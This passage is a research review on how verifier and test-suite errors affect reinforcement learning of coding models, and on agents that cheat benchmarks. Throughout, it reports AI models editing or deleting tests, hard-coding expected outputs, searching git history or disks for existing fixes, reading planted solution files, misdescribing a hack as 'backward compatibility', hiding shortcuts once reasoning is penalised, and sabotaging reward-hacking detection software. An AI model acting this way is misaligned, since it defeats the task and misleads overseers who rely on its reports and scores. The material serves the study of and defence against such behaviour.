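| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
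| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage. The repeatable false rejections also did limited damage, because the models learned to avoid the formatting mark. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, and the Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

Repeatable false acceptances were much worse, but the two trigger words had different effects. Models rewarded for "Certainly" mostly put the word in front of sound reasoning. Eventually nearly all their answers contained it and earned the same reward. The models then had nothing more to learn from, and their accuracy stopped rising. Models rewarded for "python" began writing Python code they couldn't run and made up its output.

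To find out what determines whether training leads to a plateau or a collapse, the researchers repeated the experiment with about 60 short phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on how often the model used a phrase before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Phrases that were common and appeared in worse answers caused collapse. Phrases that appeared in worse answers but were rare faded away, because the model seldom used them and correct answers earned rewards without them. Phrases that appeared in better answers led to plateaus.

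The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training would go. When the researchers halved the range of nearly correct answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first. But training went worse than before, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Using a perfect verifier in one of every ten steps largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it in one of every two. The same three patterns appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. These experiments establish that repeatable errors *can* ruin training, but they do not show how often real test suites contain such errors. A model can add "Certainly" to any answer, but it usually can't exploit a gap in one program's tests on the next task.

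### An experiment with real test suites

Zhang ran the corresponding experiment on gaps in test coverage that nobody had introduced deliberately. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about 3 tests each, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more per exercise. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 exercises, with the same settings and amount of computing. One set received rewards for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the additional tests.

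The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with each kind of reward in five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the design and main criteria before the training runs. The weak tests would count as doing no important harm if, with 95% confidence, models trained with the stronger tests were less than 1.5 percentage points better on new exercises than models trained with the weak ones. Zhang used the additional tests to score both sets of models on 292 exercises that neither had trained on.

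The models trained on the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead of those trained on the weak tests, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.75 points. But the models trained on the weak tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. The extra reward therefore overstated their progress without noticeably affecting what they learned.

Some of that reward went to good code. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that the program had real bugs in 47.57% of them (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). In the others, the additional tests were faulty, for instance because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the exercise did not allow. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang identified more of these faulty tests.

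In 11.9% of the groups in which at least one program passed the weak tests, every passing program was a false acceptance, so training rewarded only wrong programs. Even so, the share of false acceptances among rewarded programs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise.

The model seems to have kept making mistakes it made before training. Zhang had drawn 16 programs per exercise from the original model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This check takes little compute, and it predicted well on which exercises wrong programs would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Untrained models also produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs. All 55 programs in the largest group of real bugs were different, which suggests that the model had not learned a single trick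 for passing the tests.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models. The share of real bugs was again large, at 45.37% and 62.78%, and the check before training again predicted where they would appear. Further runs of 800 steps also showed no growth in false acceptances. This is good evidence that they did not grow for one of the two models, but the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points for the other.

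The result for new exercises is limited because training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the other exercises in the evaluation. The experiment cannot rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the average gain. If the models had learned more from training, test quality might have mattered more.

### Mistakes that pay on one task or on every task

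Li and colleagues suggest why the MBPP models avoided the collapse seen in the arithmetic experiments. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication questions, with a verifier that accepted one particular wrong answer to each. They kept the number of errors constant but varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer.

Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 questions, the average share rose to 16.0%, although individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference was much larger with GRPO, where the share of wrong answers in the second case rose by 66 percentage points.

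This happens because one network answers every question, so rewarding a wrong answer to one question makes the network more likely to give that answer to others. Training reverses this increase if the verifier rejects the answer on those other questions, but not if the verifier accepts it everywhere. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network.

The same reasoning would apply to code. Tests for other tasks can correct the careless handling of even-length lists that the median suite rewards, but they won't correct a mistake that almost no test suite checks for. In the multiplication experiment, fixing the one error that all the questions shared raised accuracy by up to 38 points more than fixing the same number of scattered errors. Developers who can repair only some of their tests should therefore start with those that reward the model for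 the same mistake across many tasks.

Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it on a language model. Their network has about 100,000 parameters, and the learning rate also affected whether training increased or reduced a given error. The MBPP results only partly fit the hypothesis, since false acceptances stayed level instead of declining.

### From small models to frontier training

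The MBPP experiment is the best direct evidence of how a test suite's natural errors affect training. It shows that rewarding wrong programs does not always damage a model. But its models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so it is much weaker evidence about whether the largest models would be equally unaffected.

Test-suite errors will probably cause more trouble at the frontier. A model can only exploit an error it can trigger. In one of the arithmetic experiments, a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote the word "python", so a verifier that rewarded the word did it no harm. More capable models produce a wider range of programs and are better at finding gaps when they look for them, as Rajan's attacks on test suites showed. Companies also train for longer and on larger tasks, which gives a rare but rewarded mistake more chance to spread.

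On the other hand, a stronger model solves more tasks correctly, so fewer of its rewards go to wrong programs and it has less need to exploit loopholes. These advantages shrink on the hardest tasks, which developers use to push a model beyond its current ability.

Zhang also found signs that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. Two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, read programs without running them and tried to tell correct ones from false acceptances. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.89 and 0.79 on programs from a small model, but only 0.62 and 0.64 on their own programs. Each did about as badly on the other's programs, so the difficulty seems to come from the programs rather than from leniency toward their own work. This was an exploratory comparison of two models on one set of exercises, and the small model's programs differed from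 the large models' in other ways.

Published research leaves the question open. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, few use models larger than 32 billion parameters, and most concern mathematics. The survey found no training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks. Repeating Zhang's comparison on a frontier model with real software projects would be expensive, but the companies that train such models could do it. The check Zhang made before training costs far less, and developers could apply it to any model for which they have a second, stronger set of tests.

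### Goodhart's law and proxy rewards

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, the measure is the reward, which is a proxy for what the developer wants. When the reward comes from a test suite, passing the tests is a proxy for correctness.

Skalse and colleagues defined the idea precisely in 2022. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) restates their definition, calling a proxy hackable if changing from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A policy is a model's whole pattern of behaviour, including how often it writes each program.

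By this definition, a single loophole program is enough to make a test suite hackable. A policy that always writes the loophole program is never correct but passes 100% of the time, while a policy that writes a correct program 90% of the time and a failing one otherwise passes only 90% of the time. The argument requires both policies to be possible, and it leaves out whether training would ever lead from one to the other. The MBPP tests were hackable in this sense, but 400 steps of training on them did no measurable harm. Hackability is therefore a reason to check for damage, but it does not predict how much there will be.

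Moya and colleagues ask when training makes such a change. Correctness falls if the share of passing programs that are wrong grows enough to outweigh the higher pass rate. For example, if the pass rate rises from 60% to 80% while that share grows from 20% to 50%, the model goes from being correct 48% of the time to 40%. Their analysis assumes that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer.

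In the simulations, the effect of training depended on how many accepted answers were wrong at the start. With 10% wrong, training increased correctness. With 30% wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50% wrong, it fell from the beginning.

The researchers also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. They first taught the model to copy the hint sometimes. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

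The record of that training would not have exposed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor with access only to the prompts, the answers, the verifier's verdicts and the model's internal numbers cannot, in general, determine whether the accepted answers are correct. Two possible worlds could have the same verifier, with every accepted answer right in one and some wrong in the other. Because training uses only the verdicts, it would proceed identically in both and leave the same record.

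The proof assumes the monitor has no other knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. Programmers who can judge code by reading it have such knowledge, but the overseers of a superhuman coding system would lose much of it.

Independently auditing a fairly small share of accepted answers can work nearly as well as auditing all of them. When Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the model reached 95.2% correctness, compared with 97.2% when they audited every one. Their audits were always right because the task had a known answer. For a large program that no one can judge by reading, equally accurate audits would require a better oracle than the test suite being checked.

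## Models that pass tests without solving the task

The small models trained on MBPP mostly earned undeserved rewards by accident, through mistakes they were already making before training. A coding agent, by contrast, can open files, run commands and sometimes search the web, and it may use those abilities to pass the tests without doing the work. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divide such cheating into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that gives the answer away, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the scoring. The table splits grader gaming into two behaviours because they call for different defences.

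| What the model does | Example | Does isolating the grader stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fits its program to tests it can see | Storing the answers to the three median tests | No |
| Alters the tests or the grader | Deleting a test that its program fails | Yes |
| Finds the answer elsewhere | Copying the original fix from a later version of the project | No |

Isolating the grader means keeping the tests that decide the score, and the software that runs them, where the agent cannot change them. If the agent deletes its own copy of a test, its score stays the same. But a program can still pass by returning stored copies of the expected outputs, and an agent can still pass by submitting a copied fix, which may even be correct. To prevent copying, developers have to remove the answer from everything the agent can reach.

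The isolation also has to hold while the submitted program runs, because some GPU kernels read the right answer from leftover memory without editing the grader's files.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Cheating is hard to count because someone usually has to decide whether each pass was honest. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by making honest passes impossible. They changed the tests for contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and repository tasks from SWE-bench so that they contradicted the task descriptions. If the right answer was 2, for example, a test might expect 3. They told the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if it found a faulty one. Any program that passed had therefore violated the description.

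GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one altered answer, but only 2.9% of the contest problems altered in the same way. It passed 54% of a second set of SWE-bench tasks, whose tests contradicted each other.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 also wrote code that handled particular tests as special cases, counted how many times a test had called a function so that it could change the answer, or returned objects that counted as equal to whatever a test compared them with. A grader that accepts only plain data and makes the comparison itself would stop the last method.

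Making the tests read-only helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, because it relied on editing them, and it left the other ways of cheating available. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench help explain this drop. They found many tests that required details missing from the task description, which an agent can learn by reading the tests.

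A newer experiment confirms that isolating the grader still leaves much cheating possible. *Truthgate* (2026) put the grader out of reach and gave three Claude 5.5 models impossible contest problems. Whenever the models cheated without being prompted to, they did it by writing a special case into the solution.

Impossible tasks make cheating easy to count but harder to interpret. Many developers would want an agent to correct a plainly wrong test if the instructions had not forbidden it. The cheating rates on these tasks measure how models behave when a description and its tests conflict, not how often they cheat on a sound task.

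### Held-out tests and AI judges

Held-out tests are the obvious defence against programs that fit the visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared this defence with an AI judge, a second language model that read the problem and the finished program. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard contest problems, most of which had fair tests. Each agent worked in a folder with the test cases and the script that ran them, and could edit both. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

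Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed a withheld one. The researchers read them and found that seven were cheats, three were rough shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other programs, all from Claude Code, passed even the withheld tests by using a shortcut that happened to give the right answer every time. Others contained stored answers but failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and withheld results could not have singled them out.

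On problems whose tests were fair, GPT-5 as a judge caught every cheat the researchers knew of and wrongly flagged one program. Withheld tests added little to that. But the comparison rests on only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and nobody read most of the programs that no method had flagged, so the figures would not include a cheat that every method missed.

Contest programs are also short, which makes them easier to judge. On the impossible contest problems, Zhong and colleagues' AI judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheats. On the SWE-bench tasks, where a change can involve several files, they caught only 42% to 65%. In one case the task was to stop Django from using outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence. Claude Opus 4.1 made its code prefer the outdated name and described this as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation.

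*EvilGenie* also shows how a test that is too strict can encourage cheating. In nine of the problems, the tests accepted only one of several correct answers or contradicted the description. One problem asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for the input 1 the grader accepted only (20250126, 1), which no sensible program would produce unless its author had seen the test. The three agents stored answers on four, three and two of these nine problems, and on one, three and none of the 145 fair ones. In training, such a task would reward only models that cheat. False rejections can therefore do more harm than the arithmetic experiments suggested, because a model that can see the tests may learn to fit its program to them.

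### Searching for an answer that is not there

One weakness of tasks built from real projects is that the correct fix already exists, and a carelessly prepared copy of the project may include it. Developers can remove the fix, but Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that many models still search for it.

Gui chose 20 tasks from the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The tasks came from a private collection, so they were not in any public benchmark, and they were hard enough that repeated attempts had given mixed results. Gui removed all later versions of the code, blocked network access and allowed the models only to read files and propose a solution. Nine models attempted each task three times.

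Nearly all of the models searched for the answer. They typically began honestly and started searching when they got stuck. They looked first for later changes in the project's history, then in the internal storage of Git, the software that keeps that history, and finally across the whole disk. While working on a Linux bug, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an earlier date and that the fix might still be present. After every search failed, it wrote its own solution. No model searched on two of the simplest tasks, including one to correct a malformed email address. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged action was looking up installed packages while fixing a build problem, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering.

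None of these attempts could have succeeded, and some may have been innocent. Gui's most serious category includes listing the libraries installed on the computer, which a programmer might do for good reasons. A company that wants a bug fixed would also usually be glad to hear that a fix already exists. Searching for an existing fix defeats the purpose only when the reward is meant to measure whether the model can work out the fix itself.

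Gui believes that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That would explain why models from several companies used similar sequences of commands, and why some of them reasoned about how benchmarks are built. Nobody has tested the explanation by training one model with leaks and another without. If it is right, removing the leaks will protect the reward but will not remove the habit from models that already have it.

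### Watching how the model works

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team tried to catch shortcuts by examining how the model had worked as well as whether its program passed. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history in the training environments and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it. An automated review then sorted the attempts by behaviour. Overall, 59.99% of attempts passed.

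| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected answers | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Retrieving a solution artifact, such as a leaked patch | 4.32% | 72.34% |
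| Looking up a fix from outside | 7.03% | 61.69% |

Even in this hardened environment, attempts that retrieved a solution artifact passed 12.35 percentage points more often than the average attempt. This is a correlation and may not be the effect of retrieval, since fixes may be easier to find for well-known bugs, which may also be easier to solve. The low pass rates in the table are also correlations. An agent that tampers with a test has often failed to solve the task, so it might have passed even less often without tampering.

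The team then added a monitor to the training. For each attempt, the monitor recorded the model's commands, its network and Git use, the files it opened or changed, and its final patch. It compared this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request, and a match reduced the reward. Periodically, an AI reviewer examined a sample of recent attempts, focusing on those that had passed the tests or set off the monitor, and the team added any new recurring shortcuts to the list.

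The next table compares models trained with and without the monitor, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, whether or not they passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed and flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed and not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained without the monitor passed 78% of the time, against 66% for the other model, but the monitor flagged more than half of its passes. A developer who looked only at the last row would have chosen this model. Late in training, its pass rate stayed high while its rate of unflagged passes fell sharply. Zhang's small models had not shown this divergence, but the Qwen result shows that it can happen in a capable agent working on realistic tasks.

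The improvement in honest work is less certain, because the monitor's flags also determine which passes count as honest. A shortcut the monitor misses is counted in the third row as a legitimate pass. Training penalised only the shortcuts the monitor caught, so it may have favoured undetected ones. The regular reviews make this less likely, but they also depend on an AI reviewer. An independent check of a random sample of unflagged passes would give a much better estimate of how many were honest.

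The monitor judged the model's actions, which is safer than penalizing its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

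Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated cannot reliably replace a monitor. In *Truthgate*'s experiments, the Claude models admitted every cheat when asked, though they almost never mentioned one unasked. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, in tests of hacking skills, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

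### What instructions can do

Models cheat much less when the instructions discourage it. GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of the contradictory contest problems under the loosest wording that Zhong and colleagues tried, and on 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and report faulty tests. Letting models hand a task back to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. *Truthgate* tried four one-sentence notices on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and each cut cheating by between 64% and 95% with no measurable loss of honest passes.

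Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are harder to forbid. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, along with software that records whether the agent opens those files. Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them on 34.5% of the tasks. A general request to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate to 15.9%, and a warning about a possible information leak lowered it to 5.7%. When the instructions specifically ruled out solution and test files, it never opened them.

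Roth and colleagues consider the general request the most realistic condition, since developers rarely know in advance what a model will exploit. The request raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 47.7% to 59.8%. Even with an explicit ban on reading the folder, that model's rate was 16.3%. GLM-5.2 responded by running the files, on the grounds that the ban only covered reading them.

During training, the reward can also undermine an instruction not to cheat, because a model that cheats and passes the tests still gets the full reward. Such instructions should therefore work better in everyday use than during training, unless something like the Qwen monitor removes the reward for cheating.

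### Whether stronger models cheat more

In 2025 Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models they tested cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Later results show no steady trend. Every model that AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate did not rise or fall consistently with ability. It ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher. *Truthgate* also found no steady increase with strength among its three Claude models.

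METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model it had tested before, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of its estimates a sound measure of the model's ability.

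According to AISI, how a model cheats depends substantially on the techniques used to train it, including training meant to make it behave well, and not only on its raw ability. This fits the large differences between companies' models and between models of similar strength.

Task difficulty complicates comparisons of cheating rates over time. Gui found more cheating on harder tasks, as did Roth's group. A stronger model can solve more of a fixed benchmark honestly, so it has fewer occasions to cheat there, but it may still cheat on harder tasks outside the benchmark. Gabor and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for the decline in cheating they saw in Anthropic's models. *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks. However, no model could have passed those versions honestly, and simpler projects are probably easier to cheat in.

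A model's skill at cheating is also separate from how often it chooses to cheat. Rajan's attackers were instructed to cheat, and newer models succeeded far more often than older ones. AISI similarly argues that even if the rate of cheating stays constant, a more capable model's cheating may be harder to detect and do more damage.

### Two trackers, two rankings

Two recent projects publish cheating rates for leading models, and their results differ widely. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results for several models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, runs CheatBench, which Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *CheatBench*. Two of the rows below compare successive versions of a model.

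| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench, all categories | CheatBench, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (CheatBench: GPT-6 Astra) | 0.8% | 47% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (CheatBench: Fable 5.1) | 4.1% | 46% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 5% |

Much of the difference comes from what CheatBench includes. Coding is one of its ten equally weighted categories, which also include mathematics, creative writing, board games and flattery of the user. In a typical task, the agent is supposed to do its own work, perhaps for a job interview, and comes across a clue to where someone has left the answer. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, followed the clue in every arithmetic task but never looked for the existing fix in the coding tasks, so its overall score of 72% is a poor guide to how it writes software. Muse Spark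 1.3 has the second-best overall score, at 39%, but a coding score of 50%.

CheatBench also leaves most of its rules unstated, because people usually expect honest work without listing everything that would be dishonest. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" can lower cheating rates substantially. The same model will therefore tend to cheat less on a benchmark with explicit rules.

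Reported cheating rates also depend on how cheating is counted. CheatBench counts cheating even when it fails. In the coding category, it counts a task if the model cheats in any of its recorded attempts. If a model had three attempts at each task and an independent 10% chance of cheating in each attempt, it would cheat at least once on about 27% of tasks.

Roth and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of test can reverse a ranking of models by how often they cheat. They ran the same four models on three benchmarks. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks they tried from *ImpossibleBench*, and on at most 2% of those from *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 opened planted solution files more often than the other three but cheated least on the impossible tasks. How often a model writes special cases to pass tests is apparently a poor predictor of whether it will read a planted solution.

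None of these rates estimates how often a model cheats in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks likely to elicit cheating. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating defeated METR's measurements, did something a user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. That figure includes misbehaviour other than cheating, such as uploading private data. A developer can still learn a lot by running a tracker on one model before and after a change in training, because the tasks and the counting method stay the same.

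### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

Training that rewards cheating on tests can also change what a model does when there are no tests. In a November 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on artificial documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's own production training. The model's misbehaviour started to increase when it began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of attempts, and it rose on all six of the researchers' evaluations. In one, they asked the model to work on software for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. A comparison model, trained in the same environments but discouraged from cheating, did not change in this way.

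The researchers suggest that the model had already learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct. Rewarding it for one therefore encouraged the rest. They found three measures that reduced the spread:

- Preventing the cheating itself kept the other misbehaviour from developing.
- Safety training on a wide range of situations worked better than the usual conversational kind, which made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent.
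- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model went on cheating in nearly every attempt.

The third result supports the researchers' explanation, since the model received the same rewards but had less reason to connect them with bad conduct.

Later replications found weaker effects, so the original figures are a poor guide to the results of another company's training. The original model had also read about the cheats beforehand, which may have made them easier to learn. Separate evidence supports a more modest kind of spread, from one sort of cheating to another. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training a model on examples of cheating that would do only minor harm. The model then cheated successfully much more often on tasks where the harm would be serious.

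The three measures are not interchangeable for a developer who wants correct code. Telling a model that it may cheat can keep it from behaving badly elsewhere, but training still rewards programs that do not do the task.

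## How the work of testing grows with the program

A developer who blocks every way of cheating still needs enough tests to catch ordinary bugs. A program twice as long can need more than twice as many tests, because features that work separately may fail together. For example, a hospital's booking system might correctly cancel single appointments and book weekly ones, but delete a whole weekly series when someone cancels one appointment in it.

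### Counting the combinations

A program with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three. If users can switch each feature on or off, the program has 2^n possible settings.

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three | Settings of the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | About 1.3 × 10^30 |

A program with 10 features has 45 pairs of features, and a program with 100 features has 4,950, which is 110 times as many. If a program's length grows in proportion to its number of features, a tester who writes one test per pair needs 11 times as many tests per line of code for the larger program.

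Testers can manage with far fewer tests, because one test can exercise many pairs. Ten tests can cover all four on/off combinations for every pair among 100 features. In one test, every feature is off. Each feature is on in exactly five of the other nine tests, and no two features have the same five. There are 126 ways to choose five tests out of nine, which is enough for 100 features. Any two sets of five out of nine overlap, so every two features are on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each feature is also on at least once while the other is off. For ten features, the same method takes six tests.

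This can help because most faults seem to need only a few features at once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compared failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Most failures needed only one or two particular conditions, and none needed more than six. The study covered only failures that people had noticed and explained, so it may underrepresent those that need rarer combinations.

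Even groups of six are manageable if each feature is either on or off. A random test has a 1 in 64 chance of matching any given setting of six features, so some set of about 1,600 tests covers every setting of every six features out of 100.

Real features are rarely just on or off. The order of events may also matter, and ten actions can happen in more than 3.6 million orders. Each test also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the result is correct. If a test uses 50 features at once, someone has to work out what all 50 should do together. If the test fails, someone has to find the cause. Combining features in one test reduces the number of runs much more than it reduces this work.

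### Features that work only on their own

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures how often coding agents build programs whose features work separately but not together. Its 30 tasks range in size from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. The reference solutions pass every test and range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines.

The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature each. Held-out tests combine the same features in ways the specification already requires. The researchers subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap.

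One task is to build a database. The visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might combine all three in one query, for example by joining employees to their departments, grouping them by department and keeping only some of the groups. One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, and its grouping code could not find the columns that the join had added.

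Across about 2,000 runs, the gap between the pass rates on visible and held-out tests was larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the paper's abstract gives 28). The largest gap on tasks under 10,000 lines was 21 points. On tasks over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. Individual results varied widely around this trend, with program length accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

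Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished them.

Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly prompted each agent to revise its work and tried three ways of choosing which version to develop further. Typical gaps stayed above zero throughout, and the 90th-percentile gap often widened.

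In one attempt to build a C compiler, the loop selected a worse program because it scored higher on the visible tests. The agent first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

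### What the gap measures

"Reward hacking gap" is a misleading name for most of what Zhao and colleagues found. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Failures like the database's were much more common, and the researchers say these are not deliberate. An honest programmer working from the same tests could also produce these false acceptances. The gap is good evidence that visible tests can overstate a program's quality, but a poor measure of how often agents cheat.

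A program that fails every test also has a gap of zero, so a small gap does not necessarily mean that the program works. Some attempts at the compiler did not work at all.

A simpler explanation for part of the trend with size is that the number of visible tests did not grow with the programs. Tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average, and tasks over 25,000 lines had 54, although their reference solutions were about nine times as long. The number of visible tests per thousand lines therefore fell from about ten to about one. *SpecBench* shows what can happen when a developer writes the same number of tests for a much larger program, but not how large the gap would be if the tests had grown in proportion. Larger tasks also differ in kind from smaller ones, as an operating system does from a JSON parser.

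The researchers did test whether better visible tests would help, by adding ones that combined features. The results were mixed:

- On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. This task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points.
- On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. The researchers suggest that the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that pulled closely connected code in different directions.
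- On several other tasks, the gap barely changed.

A developer can therefore fix some failures by testing more combinations, but others remain because the agent cannot yet write code that handles them.

The evidence on model strength is suggestive but imprecise. The researchers measured strength by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general academic subjects that is only loosely related to building a compiler. They also ran the open-weight models in different agent software from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the comparison partly reflects the software. But when they divided the models by SWE-bench score, the stronger group again produced more genuine solutions. Newer models program much better than those in the study, so the average gaps are probably out of date.

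Zhao and colleagues also tested the C compiler that Carlini's team of agents had built. It has 186,000 lines, more than any reference solution in the benchmark, yet its gap was only 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for agents attempting the same task from scratch. This comparison is biased in favor of Carlini's compiler, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from a suite that its developers had already used. But the compiler also passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs, so large programs don't necessarily fail when their features are used together.

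Most of the compiler's failures, however, came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The suite its developers had used contained only valid programs, so even thousands more such tests would not have exposed the problem.

### Guarding the tests on long tasks

Longer tasks also give an agent more time to look for shortcuts. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 20 tasks for *SWE-Marathon* that they estimate would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours each. They ran 13 combinations of models and agent software five times on every task, or 1,300 runs in total. Every combination solved fewer than 30% of the tasks on a single attempt.

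An AI judge reviewed the records of all 1,300 runs and found that agents had attempted to cheat in 13.8% of them. These attempts occurred on 15 of the 20 tasks. In 132 runs, the agent submitted work containing a deliberate way around the verifier, and none of those runs earned a reward.

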